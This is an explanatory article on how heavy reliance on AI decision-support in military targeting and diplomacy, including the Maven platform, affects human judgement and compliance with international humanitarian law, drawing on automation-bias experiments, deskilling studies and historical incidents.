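# Over-dependence on AI in military and diplomatic decisions and its effects on international law

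## What counts as over-dependence on AI, and which legal principles does it touch?

Over-dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) in military and diplomatic decisions means relying on an AI system more than is justified by its measured reliability and the user's ability to check it. Armed forces, cyber agencies and foreign ministries now use AI to find targets, assess threats, forecast conflicts and draft advice. Applying international law often depends on a person judging facts correctly, such as whether a building is a barracks or a school, or whether an attack is under way. Critics of military AI fear that people who rely too heavily on software will judge worse, and that this will weaken international law. Defenders answer that software could help states obey the law by gathering more facts faster.

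### From deciding to approving

The US military does much of its targeting work on the Maven Smart System, a platform by the company Palantir that combines intelligence data and helps generate and rank targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the process. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, scan live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst reviews the label. A user then selects the target, and the platform compares the aircraft or other weapons in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

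Suppose the yellow box surrounds a long truck. The analyst can ask whether it is a missile launcher or a water tanker, pull up yesterday's footage and consult another sensor. Or the analyst can glance at the box, see nothing that contradicts it, and confirm. Either way, the record shows that a human validated the target. The analyst is merely approving once nothing they are likely to see in the time they have would lead them to answer no. Further automation can leave approval as the only human step. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, describes a set-up in which an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, soldiers gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

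The same thing can happen with a diplomatic briefing, though less visibly. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the age of AI agents* describes AI agents, programs that act without waiting for a prompt, doing the work of a small diplomatic team. One reads publications and foreign media overnight and delivers a briefing at 7 a.m. Another summarises meetings, attributes positions to the participants and offers political assessments. If the morning briefing describes a neighbouring government as having hardened its position on a border dispute, the desk officer can open the original speech, check the translation and ring the embassy, or can paste the sentence into the minister's brief. If the officer just pastes it, the minister reads an assessment that several people have passed on but none of them has made.

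Diplomats already work in something like this way. *Leading from the Edge*, a 2026 article by Kruchoski, a former State Department official, describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a policy speech, synthesise diplomatic cables and draft recommendations, completing several days of work in an afternoon. Kruchoski adds that these tools are not for high-stakes use. But low-stakes and high-stakes uses are hard to separate in diplomacy, because a routine summary can become the factual basis of a serious decision.

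### What the term covers

The definition covers both reliability and checking, and reliability is easy to misread. An analyst cannot judge from a detector's overall accuracy how likely a particular alert is to be correct, because that also depends on how common the targets are. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles in an area are launchers, it produces 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so roughly one alert in six is correct. An analyst who treats each alert as 95 per cent certain is over-dependent, even though the test result was genuine. The same trust might be sensible for a column made up mostly of launchers. If nobody has tested the detector in comparable conditions, the analyst has no measured reliability to use.

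Checking can make up for a weak system, so a detector that is wrong five times in six may still be useful to someone with a second sensor and ten minutes to check. Whether people can check also depends on the software. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in a statistical AI's inputs can substantially change its outputs, and that people may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

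Researchers who run experiments on AI advice use narrower terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is stricter, counting over-reliance only when a person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the person switched. This definition allows precise measurement, but it requires a record of the first answer and knowledge of the correct one, and a targeting cell or a foreign ministry will often have neither. Luck can also affect both measures. An officer who forwards ten unread summaries, all of which happen to be accurate, has not over-relied by either measure, but is still over-dependent in the sense used here, which concerns a pattern of use and whether the user had good grounds for it.

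People can over-depend on a system without trusting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as behaviour, distinct from trust and usually unintended, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce workload. An officer may doubt the software but follow it anyway because forty more items are waiting. Automation bias is one of several causes of over-dependence. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite contrary evidence or without checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative, and it can also lead to deaths.

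Institutions can be over-dependent even when their members are careful. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Having so few staff becomes a sign of over-dependence if they could not notice a run of bad labels, or could not carry on when commanders switched the software off. CSIS also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, on how hard it was to replace Anthropic, the only company whose language model (an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write drafts) ran on Maven's classified networks. Reliance on a single supplier is primarily a procurement problem, but it also affects judgement when it stops a commander from withdrawing a model that there is reason to doubt.

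### Autonomy, error and formal control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, distinguishes over-dependence on AI from the use of autonomous weapons in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026), though public debate often conflates the two. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI. Air-defence systems can qualify, and they generally run on simple rule-based software. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends or ranks options, leaving the formal decision to a person. The ICRC is concerned that users under pressure will approve such a system's outputs without scrutiny, so over-dependence is possible even when no autonomous weapon is involved. A navy that switches on an automatic anti-missile gun in open water, after long testing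 and against a narrow class of targets, may be using autonomy without over-dependence.

Technical error is also distinct from over-dependence. If a model mislabels a bus and an analyst misses the mistake after a reasonable check, the result may be terrible, but the analyst did not rely too heavily on the model. Bad data can cause harm even when the AI works correctly. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, to what appears to be faulty historical data, and classes it as human error. Whether people checked that data less because it reached them through an AI-enabled platform is a separate question.

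Over-dependence is hard to see because the person using the system can still hold full formal authority. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Oliverio, she argued that the human who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI has cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the witnesses were worried about software that shapes the decision before any weapon is used.

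*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) provides older evidence for the same point, drawn from air-defence systems, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and AI decision-support systems. Humans are still involved in all three, for instance in authorising particular attacks, but the complexity of the task and the speed of events reduce the quality of the control they can exercise. Air-defence operators often have a couple of seconds to authorise fire, and Bode lists such difficulties among the factors in failures that brought down civilian aircraft. Meaningful human control is a contested standard under which people must understand a decision to use force and be able to change it. Arguments about it are largely about the gap between the authority humans have and their ability to exercise it.

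### Where AI now enters decisions

Targeting is the most visible use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command already used the Maven platform. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Pentagon officials gave updated figures at a conference in September. They said Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000, and had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. That averages about 340 targets a day, which shows the volume of work that human checking has to keep up with. It doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many teams work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before.

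Much military AI is used before the strike itself. RUSI lists intelligence fusion, tracking people and objects, modelling courses of action and estimating collateral damage among the targeting tasks that AI-enabled tools perform or assist. Language software can also sift intercepted communications in several languages. Mistakes in this kind of intelligence work tend to reach a commander as apparent facts, several steps after someone could have questioned them. RUSI is more tentative about cyber defence, where it suggests AI could support the security centres that monitor government networks. The ICRC describes growing use of AI in cyber operations and warns that it could increase the scale of attacks and worsen their effects on civilians.

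In diplomacy, *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists detecting early signs of conflict, simulating negotiations and drafting speeches among AI's current uses. Drafting has spread furthest. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, US State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, and the department's chat tool has reached 62,000 employees. Users report that it saves them an average of two hours a week. The fund, which paid for the tool, counts hours saved and users who would recommend it, but neither figure measures how often summaries were wrong or whether anyone noticed. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* notes that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people, but that employees still need to learn when to question the tool's answers.

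### How international law binds states

States make international law themselves, chiefly through treaties and custom, because there is no world legislature. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it after signing. A state that signs but does not ratify has not taken on the treaty's full obligations. Customary law is unwritten and forms when states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. Both elements are necessary, so states could exchange polite messages on national holidays for a century without creating a duty to send them, if they never considered the messages legally required. A customary rule binds states in general, including those that never joined a treaty on the subject, with a narrow exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

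The most detailed written rules on attack are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It had 175 parties by June 2025, but the United States and Iran signed it without ratifying and Israel never signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Custom therefore matters a great deal for the 2026 Iran war, because the core rules apply to those three states as customary law. The ICRC has documented the state behaviour and statements behind these rules in a large study, which includes *Practice Relating to Rule 1*, on distinction. Lawyers disagree more about how far custom matches the Protocol's exact wording than about the core rules.

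### The legal principles

**Distinction.** International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought, regardless of who started them. Its first rule is that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Attackers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian and presume that a school or house is not in military use.

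The principle of proportionality forbids an attack on even a lawful target when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take feasible care by verifying the target, choosing means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The legal terms "doubt", "expect" and "feasible" all depend on what a person knows and does before the strike. The ICRC states in a submission to the United Nations that the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself.

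**The ban on force and the right of self-defence.** A separate body of law, centred on the United Nations Charter of 1945, governs whether a state may fight at all. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States must immediately report to the Council any measures they take in self-defence. States and lawyers disagree about how far the right extends to attacks that have not yet begun, and a machine's threat assessment could have the most influence on the decision to use force in those cases.

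**Sovereignty and non-intervention.** The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members. Each state governs its own territory, and other states may not exercise power there without consent or some other legal basis. The related duty of non-intervention comes mainly from customary law. In 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice (the UN's principal court) described unlawful intervention as coercion in matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. A cyber operation can raise both issues even if no shots are fired.

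**Peaceful settlement of disputes.** Articles 2(3) and 33 of the UN Charter oblige states to settle their disputes by peaceful means. If a dispute endangers international peace, the parties must first seek a solution by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, arbitration or another peaceful method of their choice. Preventive diplomacy, action to stop disputes from arising or turning violent, serves the same end. The duty leaves states wide discretion, so a ministry that misreads the other side can fail at diplomacy without breaking any rule.

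**State responsibility.** A state is responsible for an act if the act breaches one of its obligations and the law treats the act as the state's own. Attribution means linking an act to whoever carried it out, and then to a state. What soldiers and officials do in an official capacity counts as the state's conduct, whichever software they used. A responsible state must stop the wrong and repair the harm. Different tests determine whether an individual commander is criminally guilty.

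### The claim under test

The argument that over-dependence weakens international law has three steps:

1. People who depend heavily on AI exercise less judgement of their own.
2. Reduced judgement leads states to break legal rules that they would otherwise have kept.
3. Repeated breaches weaken the rules themselves.

Each step needs its own evidence, since each could be true while the next is false. The loss of judgement is the easiest to study, because experimenters can give people good and bad advice on problems with known answers and see how they respond. Figures on speed do not show whether judgement has been lost. CSIS states that Maven can accelerate targeting without sacrificing "analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures for pace and staffing, not error rates.

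Showing that lost judgement causes breaches is harder. An attacker can kill civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake without breaking any rule, and deliberate breaches can happen without AI. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after US forces introduced early Maven tools in Somalia, and found no evidence that the tools had reduced it. This weakens confident promises that AI will reduce civilian harm. But to show that lost judgement caused breaches, someone would have to establish that the strikes were unlawful and that more careful humans would have avoided them. The fault may also lie in policy. The ICRC warns that where a targeting method is already unlawful, AI will repeat the harm faster and on a larger scale. It also accepts that careful use of decision-support systems may improve compliance,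 for instance by bringing together information about where civilians are, in which case people could exercise less judgement of their own and commit fewer breaches.

Evidence that a rule has weakened has to come from how states justify what they do and how others respond. Counting violations proves little, because a rule may be no weaker after a state breaks it if the state denies doing so and others condemn the conduct. Bode describes how rules can also weaken without any breach. Social norms, the unwritten and rarely discussed sense of what is appropriate, can shift as militaries design and use AI systems, until a few seconds of human attention is accepted as control.

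## Do people defer to AI advice when they should not?

In the experiments closest to military work, a minority of people gave up their own answer for a wrong one because an AI system recommended it. How many people do this depends on who they are and how hard the advice is to check. Researchers have barely studied tired staff working through hundreds of recommendations. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right.

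### How automation bias develops

Automation bias often starts as a sensible habit. Suppose an analyst reviews the labels that a detector puts on vehicles. In her first week she checks every label against a second image and finds nearly all of them correct. Checking takes time and rarely changes anything, so she begins to check only the labels that look odd. A month later she believes a vehicle is a missile launcher because the detector labelled it one, whereas at first the label only prompted her to look. As a result, she approves wrong labels that do not look odd.

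People who defer to AI advice when they should not are not necessarily lazy. An analyst, for example, may be working hard on another screen. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced the problem to how people divide their attention.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, calls errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a detector fails to mark people in a courtyard, and the analyst never looks at the raw video that shows them. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when the detector labels a water tanker as a launcher and the analyst confirms the label even though the tanker's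 hose is visible. Errors of omission are harder to investigate afterwards because a missing warning may leave no record.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants in an experiment with prescribing software missed errors the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. But when the alerts were right, prescribing errors fell sharply. An organisation that counted only the mistakes people made by following the software would miss that benefit.

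Deferring to a machine can also be correct. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than even an elite pilot could.

### Ignoring a machine that is right

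The usual military example of algorithm aversion comes from the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser. On 3 July 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported 290 deaths. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their course, speed and height.

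The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared recordings from the ship's Aegis system with the crew's memories. Aegis had shown the airliner climbing throughout, but several crew members believed it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The captain heard such reports in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. One operator recalled a height of 7,800 feet when the system showed more than 12,000. The investigators suspected "scenario fulfillment": a crew member convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter seems to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They wrote that a captain relying solely on the system's data might not have fired.

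Many retellings oversimplify the Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Pentagon's review, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to the crew. The belief that the airliner was a fighter also came partly from a machine. An operator reading the identification signals that aircraft transmit had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it apparently picked up a military code from another aircraft. The crew trusted this misleading signal and disregarded the correct reading of the airliner's height. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct height would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. The case shows that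 people under stress can disregard accurate data, but it is weaker evidence that trusting the machine would have saved the airliner.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Vincennes with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles, which misidentified two coalition aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Army guidance made automatic operation the default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a soldier confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. The Navy, by contrast, trained Aegis crews to put human decisions first. The two services took opposite approaches to similar technology, and both killed people they had not meant to attack.

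### What the military experiments found

Accidents show that both kinds of mistake happen, but not how often. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured this by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries in Europe, Asia, North America and Oceania, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see every feature clearly.

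After participants answered, most received advice and could change their answers. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and it was either right or wrong. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, and making the round harder raised it by about 3.5. People's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, had a larger effect. Those with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret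 this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who know nothing or a lot. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

These results are better evidence of who is willing to defer than of who defers wrongly, though, because switching is not always automation bias. The advice was right in half of the conditions that included it, so many people who switched were correcting a mistake. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

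In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring wrongful deference. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

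| Measure | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice, from the descriptive tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice, from the main text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, raw share of easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, raw share of easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

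The paper does not explain why it gives two sets of switching figures, but in both the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. The most useful result is the estimated chance of following wrong advice, which covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, do not overlap. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested than when it did not (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the description made little difference to the matched members of the public.

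Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, but the 45 per cent figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 1,592, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a participant who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed was counted as rejecting correct advice.

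### How far the West Point result reaches

The cadets' result is encouraging for armed forces, but it does not show why they were more careful than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI were the reason, but in their statistical model neither background in AI nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. Other reasons may include the kind of person West Point admits or a feeling among cadets that the task concerned their future job. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and wider exposure to AI since then could account for part of the gap.

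The sample also has limits. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6 per cent completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. They were students, and the median participant finished in 12 minutes. They had only seconds for each aircraft, which created some time pressure, but they were not at the end of a night shift, had no other decisions waiting, and knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. It is unclear whether fatigue, a heavier workload or higher stakes would make automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task, and in the prescribing experiment, interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference.

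The design also excluded errors of omission. Every participant had to answer before any advice appeared, so nobody could miss a threat because a machine had failed to flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. A platform that shows an analyst the label and the image together lacks that protection, so its users might defer more often than these participants did.

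### Why a more accurate system can make people worse at checking

Improving the software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people learn to check by finding mistakes, and a consistently accurate aid makes few. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, cites experiments in which users who had seen a system fail during training checked it more afterwards.

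Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors stop 40 and let 10 through. After a long run of good recommendations, the same reviewers become less attentive and catch only 20 per cent, so they stop 10 and let 40 through. The software is as accurate as before and a human still reviews every recommendation, but four times as many errors reach the commander. The review now makes little difference, because about 4 per cent of the recommendations that go forward are wrong, compared with 5 per cent if nobody reviewed them.

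An older system that is wrong 20 per cent of the time makes 200 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If its reviewers stay alert because they keep finding mistakes, and catch 80 per cent of them, 40 errors get through. A newer system that makes only 50 errors is no safer in use if its less attentive reviewers miss 40 of them. If they caught half, only 25 would get through and the upgrade would be worthwhile. An armed force therefore cannot judge the upgrade from the software's accuracy alone. It also has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. Reviewers who wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the newer system's 950 correct recommendations would lose 95 of them.

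The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review for policymakers, concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The aircraft experiments support the point about the task, since people switched more in harder rounds. On the interface, the report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI. Targeting software that let users approve with one tap but required a written reason for refusal would encourage the same behaviour. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The evidence on accountability is thinner.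 The safety report lists greater personal accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation, but gives no figure for its effect.

### Does skill fade when the machine does the work?

Reviewers who lose the skill to recognise errors will miss them even when they are paying attention. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions lose the skills they need to supervise it. This is plausible, but the article provides no measurements, and the best ones come from medicine.

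In a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for growths, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced the software and 22.4 per cent in the three months after, a relative fall of about a fifth. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

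A more recent and better-designed trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from those at the start. The trial cannot rule out a modest loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The software had also never improved their results, so they may not have relied on it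 much. Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with the software did better in later procedures, though it included only six doctors.

All these doctors still steered the instrument and searched the bowel themselves. Pilots on long automated flights get less practice, so they are more like someone who only approves an AI's recommendations. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but they also describe a flurry of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand, and one crash with several causes can't show how much skill the crew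 had lost.

### From clinics and cockpits to staff officers and diplomats

The medical findings apply best to analysts who look for objects in images. Like a doctor watching a screen, they repeat the same visual task while a machine marks what it detects. But they get much less feedback than doctors, who can learn from a laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma. A targeting analyst may never learn who was inside a building. If people become careful by seeing a system fail, analysts who rarely see its failures will have less reason to check its output.

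Staff officers also work in teams and under orders, and no experiment on individuals measures the effects of this. Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders write standard procedures directing personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault, even if no operator is biased. Patriot's automatic default was one such procedure. Well-trained officers could score highly on the aircraft test and still pass on bad recommendations because their unit expects them to.

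The evidence is weakest for diplomats. None of these experiments tested them, and many of their questions, such as whether a rival government is bluffing, have no answer that anyone can look up in time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that language models give advice on many subjects in the same voice, so users have few ways to judge it unless they have a procedure for checking advice on that subject. According to *Trusting the Tool*, recent research on office work found that fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which writing with a chatbot shifted both the opinions in the text and the writer's own opinions towards the chatbot's. A diplomat would find such a shift hard to notice, because the draft would match their own view. The finding about effort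 probably applies as well, because checking a summary of a long cable properly requires reading the cable, which diplomats often use the summary to avoid.

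## How does AI-assisted targeting affect the duties of attackers?

Attackers have the same legal duties whether or not software helped them find the target. But heavy reliance on AI makes it easier for a force to complete every step of its targeting procedure without anyone doing the thinking each step is meant to ensure. Armed forces publish how fast they work but seldom publish their error rates, so it is hard to say how often this has happened.

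### The rules on attack and whom they bind

Four articles of Additional Protocol I contain most of attackers' duties. Article 50 defines civilians and Article 52 defines military objectives, and both require attackers to presume civilian status in cases of doubt. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including disproportionate ones.

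Article 57 sets out the precautions attackers must take. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the attack would cause excessive harm. They must also do everything "feasible" to verify targets, which many states read as everything practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A platoon under fire can therefore check less than a planning staff with time and a drone available.

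The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so they owe these duties only through customary law. Customary law also covers wars against armed groups such as Hamas or al-Shabaab, which the Protocol generally does not. Both states accept distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as custom, but the duty to presume protected status in cases of doubt is less settled. The ICRC's study of customary law records Israel's view that this presumption applies only when a commander has significant doubt, not whenever there is a slight chance of a mistake. The Pentagon's 2015 law-of-war manual denied that custom contained such a presumption, but under a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these versions sets a percentage, so a targeting system's confidence score of 80 does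 not settle whether legal doubt remains.

### One target, from sensor to strike

When a drone films a truck parked beside a house, the force adds the footage to whatever else it has collected about that spot. Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and displays them on a single map. Verification depends on these sources, but the map can hide that one layer dates from this morning and another from five years ago. Verification also depends on the data used to train the software. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) gives the example of an enemy that unlawfully uses one ambulance or school bus, after which a system might treat all such vehicles as military objectives.

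When a detector labels a truck a missile launcher, it describes what the truck looks like, whereas Articles 50 and 52 of Additional Protocol I depend on who people are and what objects are used for. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in which that difference may have been fatal. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the failure was that nobody established who was in it.

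The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) warns that a system tracking how people move could misidentify a disabled civilian as a threat, and that staff are likely to miss the error when the output fits their assumptions.

Next, someone nominates the truck as a target. A high ranking does not establish that the truck contributes to military action, or that destroying it now would bring a definite advantage. It can also be unclear who is supposed to check. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how American staff early in the war in Ukraine shared "points of information", which they kept just short of the legal definition of a target. Ukrainian forces sometimes acted on them within seconds. If the Americans considered a point only a tip and the Ukrainians assumed it had already been checked, nobody verified it.

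Over-dependence on AI does the most damage to verification. Suppose the detector is wrong about one truck in ten, and an independent source is also wrong one time in ten. Both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. But if the second source is a software summary of reports that already include the detector's label, the two will agree nearly every time, and the error rate will stay close to one in ten. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes this structure in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as several algorithms, each with its own flaws, feeding into one another. An analyst who counts three agreeing indicators has done little to verify the target if all three came from the same detection.

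After identifying a target, an AI targeting platform may also propose a weapon. If it ranks the options by time to strike, it will place a jet that is four minutes away with a large bomb above a drone that is fifteen minutes away with a small missile, even though the small missile might spare a civilian house. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to choose the drone in this case if it is feasible, so a user who habitually accepts the top suggestion can neglect this duty without realizing it applies.

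The lawyer who reviews a strike and the commander who approves it are both likely to see a summary of the analyst's assessment. Suppose the analyst briefly thought that a truck identified as a launcher might be a water tanker, but the form had no space to record that doubt. The lawyer will then advise on a strike against a launcher, and the advice can be legally correct but useless because the lawyer never learned of the doubt.

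Attackers must cancel a strike once the danger to civilians "becomes apparent", so somebody has to be watching and able to stop the weapon. If two children come out of a targeted house between approval and impact, a team that has already moved on to the next target will not see them. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, so attackers cannot escape the duty to cancel by choosing not to look, but a crowded schedule can unintentionally leave nobody watching.

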